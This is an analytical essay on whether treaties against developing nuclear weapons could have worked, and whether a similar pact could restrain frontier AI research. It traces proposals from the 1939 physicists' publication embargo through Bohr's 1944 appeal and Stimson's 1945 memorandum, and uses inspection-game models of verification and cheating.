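# Could a treaty against developing nuclear weapons have worked, and could a similar one restrain AI research?

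## What a treaty against developing a weapon must do

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Between 1939 and the 1950s, scientists and officials proposed several agreements to stop the development of these weapons. They did so before anyone had built one, during the four years when only the United States had them, and again while the far more powerful hydrogen bomb was still theoretical. Those proposals failed, but some later treaties capped the arsenals of nuclear-armed states, and others kept states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

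That history raises the question of whether diplomacy could have stopped governments from building nuclear weapons, or at least kept the weapons from spreading. It also raises the question of whether a similar agreement could restrain research on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers now want the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI research together. Answering either question requires some understanding of what such an agreement must do and why states so seldom achieve it.

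### Three kinds of agreement

A non-development agreement is a pledge by states not to create a technology that some or all of them do not yet have. Non-proliferation means stopping a weapon that some states already have from spreading to others. Arms limitation caps or cuts weapons that the parties already hold, as the naval treaties of the 1920s did with battleships. In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic energy under an international authority or binding international rules. It fell into more than one of these categories, because it would have taken the bomb from the one country that had it and barred all others from making one.

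A single violation matters more under some of these bargains than under others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that an agreement leaving a technically proficient state with a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one leaving it with none. An extra hidden warhead changes little when a state already has a hundred, but under a non-development agreement, where nobody else has any, a single hidden one could change nearly everything.

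### What a bomb needs and what an AI model needs

Friess, Kütt and colleagues explain in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every nuclear explosive, from the 1945 designs to modern thermonuclear warheads, needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In this reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The usual fissile materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

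Neither weapons-grade uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in usable form. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variant that a weapon needs. The rest is uranium-238, and the two are so similar chemically that separating them is slow and expensive. Weapons-grade uranium is typically at least 90 percent uranium-235. Plutonium forms in reactors when neutrons convert some of the uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it. Extracting plutonium is chemically easier than enriching uranium, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

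These plants accounted for most of the cost of the first bombs. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the roughly $1.9 billion that the American wartime programme had spent by the end of 1945. About 80 percent went on producing fissile material and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Anyone hoping to prevent a first bomb could therefore look for a few enormous factories.

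Weapons material is much easier to hide than the plants that make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says advanced programmes can build one with 3.5. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world has about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it outside international safeguards, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Eight kilograms is about one seventy-thousandth of that plutonium, so proving that a country has kept nothing back is far harder now than it would have been in 1945.

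A frontier AI model, one of the most capable at a given time, has no single ingredient like fissile material. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the model does a little better at its task. Skilled people, increasingly with help from AI, must devise better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips and data.

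Computing power, or compute, is the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant, because the chips fill large buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls it the main input of a frontier lab. But a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so a busy data centre is not by itself evidence of a forbidden project. A model's weights are also just a file, and anyone who copies them has the model without having to train it.

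### Five requirements

A treaty against developing either technology needs a definition of what it forbids, a reason for states to join, a way to detect cheating, time to respond, and a response that deters.

A treaty's definition of what it bans largely determines what inspectors have to look for. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weaponization is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of its military bases and pass off as testing conventional explosives. A ban on production is therefore easier to verify, even though the finished bomb is what people fear. Similarly, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification will be much easier if the rules for AI cover only the most capable systems.

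States also have to want the agreement, though not necessarily for idealistic reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and argues that policymakers have historically pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Mixed motives can widen support for a deal. But because states also seek advantage, one that expects to win a race will probably be hard to recruit until it starts to doubt it will win.

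A treaty must be able to detect violations by governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of equipment built for the 1987 American–Soviet INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which told types of missile apart by their neutron emissions. Nothing comparable can yet show in advance that an AI system will be harmful, though monitoring chips might fill part of the gap. A right to inspect also does little if no state uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever carried one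 out.

Inspectors can miss some violations if they catch the important ones early enough. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said in a December 1987 speech that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation of the INF Treaty in time to respond (the speech is in the same file as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile, but argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops on them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, and that the missiles would be of little use otherwise. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to a non-development agreement, because a first bomb, or a secret AI system, might matter a great deal before its owner had done anything so visible.

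The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, stressed the last requirement. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argues that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to come out ahead anyway. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) examines a 1961 article in which Iklé distinguished "restorative" responses, which bring back the military situation from before the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. If the injured party only restores the earlier situation, a violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Sceptics doubt that the United States does even that much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, says that the country is typically reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long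 after its opponents have stopped. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful in 2001, and cited an American negotiator who credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position in the 1990s, though North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats on a treaty without being caught in time, loses 5 if it is caught in time, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating yields 10(1 − p) − 5p on average, or 10 − 15p, so the state does better by complying only when p is above two thirds. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives the general rule that, to deter cheating with a gain of d and a penalty of b, the chance of escaping detection must stay below b/(b + d), which is one third in this example.

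If the penalty rises to 20, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. With no penalty, which is Iklé's restorative case, any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. False alarms slightly raise the required chance of detection, because they lower the reward for honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, and each accusation lowers its payoff by 2, the required chance rises from about 67 to 68 percent.

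Delay in detecting cheating can do more damage. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain from cheating grows until inspectors discover the cheating. If the gain grows by 10 a year and the penalty is still 5, a state caught after six months breaks even, and one caught after nine months gains more than it loses.

Gan models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. A secret advance is worth 0.7 more to a country than honest restraint if the rival doesn't respond, and 1.5 less if the rival finds out and the race resumes. By Avenhaus's rule, a 32 percent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating.

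Timely detection gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding compute. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years in. Inspectors therefore have to work faster to keep the same odds of catching a cheater in time, and after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8.

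Deterrence in this sense only makes cheating not worth the risk, which may not be enough where one success could be catastrophic. At the 32 percent threshold, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Gan's formula implies that holding its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring from the first day, more than three times what either country would pay for.

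### When inspection is itself a danger

Besides costing money, inspection can expose military secrets. Suppose that the treaty is worth 4 to a state, compared with having no treaty, and that complete openness to inspectors would expose secrets worth 9. Suppose also that the loss from partial openness is proportional, so that a detection chance of p means a loss of 9p. An honest state and a cheating one both bear this loss, so the two-thirds threshold does not change. At that threshold, however, the loss is 6, which is more than the treaty is worth. The state will accept a detection chance of at most 4/9, or about 44 percent, while its rival needs at least 67 percent to feel safe. Both would gain from a treaty that each kept, but no version of it is acceptable to both. If complete openness meant a loss of only 5, the state would accept a detection chance of up to 80 percent, and anything between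 67 and 80 percent would be acceptable to both.

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason that arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm, and the other might respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. If the second state can see enough with its spies and satellites, the two can make a "closed" deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, and openness improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. The inspecting state may then prefer to exploit what it has learned rather than keep the deal, and the other state, expecting this, refuses inspections.

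Without the trade-off, a deal in the model is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties can keep adding inspections until cheating becomes obvious. This assumes that enough access makes cheating obvious, which seems a safe assumption for battleships and enrichment plants but a much less safe one for software.

Their most vivid evidence comes from Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing international inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Tapes that surfaced later recorded Saddam and senior officials worrying that inspections threatened the regime's security. The CIA had in fact infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's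 palaces or to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without anyone's permission. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused, partly because the Admiralty feared revealing that stocks of war material had sunk to a "dangerously low level". Coe and Vaynman argue that during the Cold War, satellites made it possible in 1972 to agree on the kind of missile limits that had failed in 1964, and that the INF Treaty became possible once negotiators had narrowed the inspections.

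The cases fit the theory well, and the Iraqi tapes are unusually direct evidence of motive. It is harder to say how much the theory explains in general. These three contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, according to the paper, but their size is little evidence of how often the trade-off blocked a deal. Sometimes the obstacle comes earlier. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) begins with the question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

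Coe and Vaynman suggest some possible solutions: a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better sensors for monitoring from a distance, and more open societies, which have less to lose from inspections. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to AI. Inspectors must look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, and inspections reveal more when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though it considers a ban limited to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, more promising.

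### Judging what might have been

Any claim about whether an early nuclear treaty could have worked is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if some past decision or condition had been different. Such claims are easy to make, so the same three questions have to be asked about each historical case.

*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to having no agreement. A nearly finished treaty text is weak evidence that the parties preferred an agreement. By May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that Washington did not want an agreement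 at the time.

Coe and Vaynman believe that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. They may be right, but in practice the United States would have had to give up trying to overthrow him, which is a much larger change than a better inspection procedure. The more such changes an alternative outcome needs, the less of a near miss it was.

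The agreement might only have delayed nuclear weapons, though a decade's delay can be valuable. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political change in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

The early nuclear years are only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put less weight on the failure itself than on how the people involved took in information, formed beliefs and chose their strategies.

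## Before the first bomb: scientific secrecy in 1939 and Bohr's appeal in 1944

Physicists were the first to try to keep the bomb from a government, and their method was to stop publishing. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. A chain reaction was possible if each split released more than one new neutron, but at the start of 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep a positive result out of the journals, where German scientists would read it.

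Szilard had worried about this for years. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the participants' papers, he suggested in 1935 to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists correctly thought that the chain reactions Szilard then had in mind were unworkable, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

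### Who refused to keep quiet, and why

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was the first to refuse. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that both he and Fermi were trying to be cautious, but that Fermi did so by playing the danger down while he himself assumed the worst and took precautions.

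On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a rival laboratory in Paris. He said only that the Americans were discussing secrecy and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Two teams at Columbia had just found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publishing them.

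By the end of the month the plan was mostly worked out. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that a bomb was practical or that the secret could be kept, but he went along with the plan.

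The French did not agree to withhold publication. In cables to Szilard, Joliot's team first called the plan reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot answered that he was for publishing now. He gave a better reason in his letter of 19 April, where he accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

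Weart found several other motives. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The French also needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. And they doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

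Columbia's physics chairman, George Pegram, then decided to publish as well. Szilard later said the decision rested on a mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard himself had told the man, under a pledge of secrecy.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Paul Harteck, a Hamburg physicist, told the German military that the new physics would probably yield an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that a week after the French paper, German scientists met under the Ministry of Education to found a committee on fission, the "Uranium Club".

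Weart writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success". He seems right that the pact was nearly agreed, but he seems to overstate what it could have done. German scientists had discovered fission, and neither they nor the Soviets were to be members. The crucial measurement took ingenuity and a strong neutron source, but once Szilard had his source he needed only an afternoon. Silence might have gained months, or perhaps a year. The pact also wouldn't have been an agreement against development, since its members would have continued the research in private. Szilard spent that summer trying to interest the American government in the research.

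### What the silence hid and what it revealed

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that there might still be a chance for "a sort of second line of defense". A second effort at secrecy did follow, and it worked much better than the first.

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon and asked the editor, John Tate, not to print it. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. This made carbon a good moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side.

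German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, got too high a figure, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Plokhy's simpler explanation is that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, had no access to pure graphite. The two accounts are compatible, because impurities in graphite absorb neutrons. The Germans would have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth obtaining.

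In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Then two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of the same process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy. Around the start of June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had already begun to organise a committee to which journal editors would send every paper on fission. The committee let the harmless papers through and withheld the rest, without any government taking part. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

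The secrecy scheme that had failed in 1939 succeeded in 1940 mainly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. It was also much easier to organise, because everyone whose consent mattered was now on the same side and a handful of editors controlled what was published.

But readers could see that something was missing. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and added that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he concluded other countries were secretly working on a bomb, and that he wrote to senior scientists, officials and Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, according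 to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*.

Publicity had alerted the Soviets too. In May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on uranium research. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the clipping to his father, a leading Soviet geochemist, and by the end of July the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission. Withholding papers probably kept useful numbers from German and Soviet physicists, but it could not hide the project's existence. Flerov's method was a crude way to monitor a rival, because he could not learn from it how large the American effort was or how far it had got.

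### The race with Germany

In a letter that Szilard drafted in August 1939, Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was already at work (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, thinks it unlikely that history could have turned out differently at this point, because Einstein and Szilard were determined and had thought of other messengers in case the first one failed. One was the aviator Charles Lindbergh, until they learned he was campaigning to keep America out of the war.

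That may well be right about the letter, but the letter produced only a committee and $6,000. The large commitments came in 1941 and 1942, after a British scientific committee known as MAUD had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and it is easier to imagine those decisions going differently.

Germany had started earlier. When the war began, Army Ordnance took over the uranium work and assigned the country's leading physicists to it. But in December 1939 Heisenberg calculated that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235, a huge overestimate. By the autumn of 1941, Plokhy writes, Heisenberg no longer believed that Germany could build a bomb before the war ended, and he worried that the Americans would. He later claimed that news of American military funding had reached Germany at about the time war broke out, but the American military was not yet funding a bomb.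 Both sides were therefore afraid of programmes that had hardly begun.

Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the project. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who came away expecting little. German scientists continued working on a small scale, mostly towards a reactor. Germany had in effect stopped pursuing a bomb by that summer, when the American army took over the US bomb project and began expanding it to an industrial scale.

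The Allies took more than two years to find this out. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the advancing armies to investigate German science, captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. But a letter from the Alsos scientist Gerard Kuiper shows that he was still worried in mid-March 1945. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), which takes German nuclear work much more seriously than most historians do, reproduces the letter.

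By then the project had other reasons to continue. It had cost well over a billion dollars, and Japan was still fighting. On 23 April 1945 General Leslie Groves, its director, wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Hardly anyone left the project on learning that the Germans had given up their own. One who did was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined to deter Hitler and who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944.

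### Whether a wartime pact was possible

The nearest thing to a chance of agreement between the two sides came in September 1941, when Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg suggested after the war that he had wanted to raise the possibility of physicists everywhere declining to build the bomb. But in unsent letters that his family released in 2002, Bohr recalled Heisenberg saying that Germany was developing atomic weapons and that they might decide the war. Even if Heisenberg's account is right, neither man could have committed a government to an agreement. The British probably wouldn't have accepted any promise from Hitler's Germany either, since Hitler had already broken the Munich agreement.

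Some monitoring was possible without Germany's consent. In 1944 American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for radioactive xenon, which reactors release, and the Alsos mission tested river water. Neither found signs of a large reactor. British intelligence and the Norwegian resistance watched the plant in Norway that supplied Germany's heavy water, and saboteurs and bombers attacked it. These methods could probably have detected a plutonium industry like the American one, but they were much less suited to finding an enrichment plant or a small laboratory.

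Arguably, good intelligence would have been enough without a pact. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all considered the bomb between 1939 and 1942, and none made an all-out effort. Britain, short of resources, merged its work into the American project. Only the United States made an all-out effort, and scientists had to lobby for two years to bring it about. If Washington had known in the summer of 1942 that Germany was scaling down, it might have judged the expense unjustified too.

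I would be cautious about this.

 

The Americans would have had to believe reports Germany could have planted, and trust the Germans not to change their minds. A weapon that might end a war also appeals to a government whether or not its enemy is building one.

### Bohr's proposal

Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working with the Americans. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he was sure that, as things stood, the alliance with the Soviet Union would not last after the war, and he expected an arms race. He also believed that bombs would become much easier to build within a decade or two.

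Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, before they had a finished bomb and while the three countries were still allies. They would give no technical details, but would say that they wanted to discuss controlling the new weapon. They would then see how Stalin responded.

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, passed these ideas on to the president, and Bohr had the impression that Roosevelt was open to them. On 16 May 1944 Bohr met Churchill in London, but Churchill spent much of the half hour arguing with his scientific adviser Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, and Bohr never properly made his case. Six days later he tried again by letter, reporting on the American project and warning about the competition that would follow (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*).

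Bohr set out the argument more fully in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July, and later published much of it in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that without an agreement on controlling the new materials, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Preventing a secret competition would require states to exchange information and be open about their industry, including military preparations, and he thought no state would agree to this without a guarantee of common security in return. He wanted the matter raised immediately, because an offer made before the bomb was ready would not look like a threat. He suggested that scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first, unofficial contact.

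Bohr's memorandum left most of the arrangement unspecified, including who would inspect what, whether and when the United States would give up its bombs, and what should happen if Stalin refused or cheated. Bohr acknowledged that control would raise complex technical and administrative problems and left them to the statesmen. This was partly deliberate, since he thought each side could find out whether the other was sincere only by discussing concessions. But it gave Roosevelt only a general approach, with no specific terms to consider.

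Roosevelt met Bohr on 26 August for more than an hour. By Bohr's account, the president agreed that an approach to Stalin had to be tried and thought that Churchill would come to agree. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and signed a short note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the atomic bomb project. In the note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), they rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project with the aim of international control. They agreed that the matter should remain "of the utmost secrecy", that they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

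It is hard to know what Roosevelt really thought. On 22 September he told Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, about Frankfurter's visit. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president had apparently professed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Roosevelt habitually let visitors leave encouraged. The Hyde Park note is better evidence of his views than his reported enthusiasm, because it carries his initials and the only account of the enthusiasm comes from Bohr.

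### Bush and Conant ask for inspectors

Bush had not seen the Hyde Park note, but he gathered that the president was thinking of an Anglo-American monopoly, which alarmed him. On 30 September 1944 he and James Conant, the president of Harvard and his deputy on the bomb project, sent Stimson a memorandum on what to do after the war.

They expected a working bomb before August 1945 and, some time later, a hydrogen bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful. Any country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years, they thought, so relying on secrecy would be foolish. They recommended publishing everything except manufacturing and military details once the first bomb had been demonstrated. An international office would then oversee a free exchange of scientific information. As soon as practical, its staff would get access to laboratories and military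 establishments in every country, including the United States.

This plan supplied much of what Bohr had left out. But it allowed states to build bombs rather than banning them, and Bush and Conant hoped that if everyone knew what everyone else had, nobody would use them. It also faced the transparency–security trade-off, since inspectors in Soviet military establishments would have seen far more than atomic work. Bush and Conant expected great resistance, mentioning Russia in particular, but thought the danger great enough to justify trying.

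Their estimate of the time available was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. Groves had thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, and officials who believed him had less reason to negotiate quickly.

### The Franck Report and Stimson's memorandum

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, including Szilard and chaired by the German refugee James Franck, advised the United States against a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed that it first reveal the bomb in a demonstration for representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The Diplomat's *What If the United States Had Told the Soviet Union* quotes their central claim that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a deal.

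The report called for real controls as well as trust, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. It suggested either rationing uranium ore, so that no country could accumulate enough for weapons, or keeping account of every pound mined. It acknowledged that rationing would also rule out large-scale nuclear power. For readers who thought an agreement hopeless, it argued that if a race was coming anyway, using the bomb would start it early and shorten the American lead.

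A second panel, which included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, disagreed with the first about the demonstration and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. But it too advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation. So scientists on both sides of the argument over Hiroshima wanted to inform the Soviets. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or mention control.

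Stimson made the last of these proposals on 11 September 1945, after Hiroshima and shortly before he retired. At Potsdam he had thought the United States should not share control of atomic energy with a police state until that state became freer. He now told Truman that demanding internal Soviet changes would only cause resentment, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. He wanted the United States, with British backing, to approach Moscow directly instead of through a large international body.

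Stimson's terms were more specific than Bohr's. He proposed that the United States stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. He said nothing about inspectors. He wrote that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

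That omission made the proposal simple enough to put to Stalin in a single conversation, but it also weakened the proposal. The United States would have stopped work publicly, while a Soviet government that continued in secret would have run little risk of exposure. Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September and split. Within two months the United States, Britain and Canada had chosen to go through the United Nations, which Stimson had advised against. That choice led to the Baruch Plan of 1946.

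### What Stalin already knew

The Soviets had known about the project for years, although all these proposals assumed that they had something important to learn. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books says Soviet intelligence obtained the MAUD report, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, with drawing Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. The decree that started the Soviet project, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), is dated 28 September 1942, when the Germans were fighting their way into Stalingrad.

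The Soviet project stayed small for the rest of the war. In late September 1944, within days of the Bush–Conant memorandum, its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to Beria to complain about the lack of support. On 2 October Boris Merkulov, the head of state security, reported to Beria on continuing efforts to learn more about atomic work abroad, and noted that important information on the American work had come in during 1942 and 1943 (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*).

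So when Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, Stalin understood him, though Churchill was certain that he had not. Marshal Zhukov, who was present afterwards, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told Molotov, his foreign minister, about the conversation, and that Molotov answered that they would have to get Kurchatov to speed things up. Zhukov published this 25 years later and under Soviet censorship, so the wording may not be exact. Stalin did order a crash programme after Hiroshima.

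### Would telling Stalin have made a difference?

The espionage supports Bohr's argument in one respect. The Hyde Park policy was meant mainly to keep the project secret from Stalin, but he already knew about it, so telling him that it existed would have given away almost nothing. He also knew that his allies were hiding it from him, which gave him some evidence that they meant to use the bomb against him after the war.

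The same facts suggest that telling Stalin about the bomb would not have built much trust. He would have learned only that Roosevelt was willing to tell him, which was a small gesture compared with the quarrels over Poland and the delayed invasion of France. He might also have taken it as a threat, however kindly Roosevelt put it. Beria is said to have suspected that some of the spies' reports were disinformation. Official confirmation would have removed that doubt and might have led the Soviet Union to start its crash programme sooner, although in 1944 it had little uranium and was still fighting a land war.

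Disclosure was not entirely Roosevelt's decision. Under the agreement he and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, neither country could pass information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. Churchill firmly opposed disclosure, so Roosevelt would have had to persuade or overrule him. This was probably possible, because Britain depended so heavily on American help.

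An agreement to do without the bomb would have required much more than a conversation. Roosevelt, and after him Truman, would have had to give up a weapon the country had paid for and not yet used, or at least accept limits on it. Stalin would have had to trust an American promise while the Americans knew how to build the bomb and he did not, and to admit foreign inspectors to a country that hid even ordinary economic statistics. None of the documents from 1944 and 1945 shows that either government preferred such a bargain to having its own bomb. Bohr's appeal was therefore a missed chance to begin a conversation, but it is doubtful that it could have led to a treaty.

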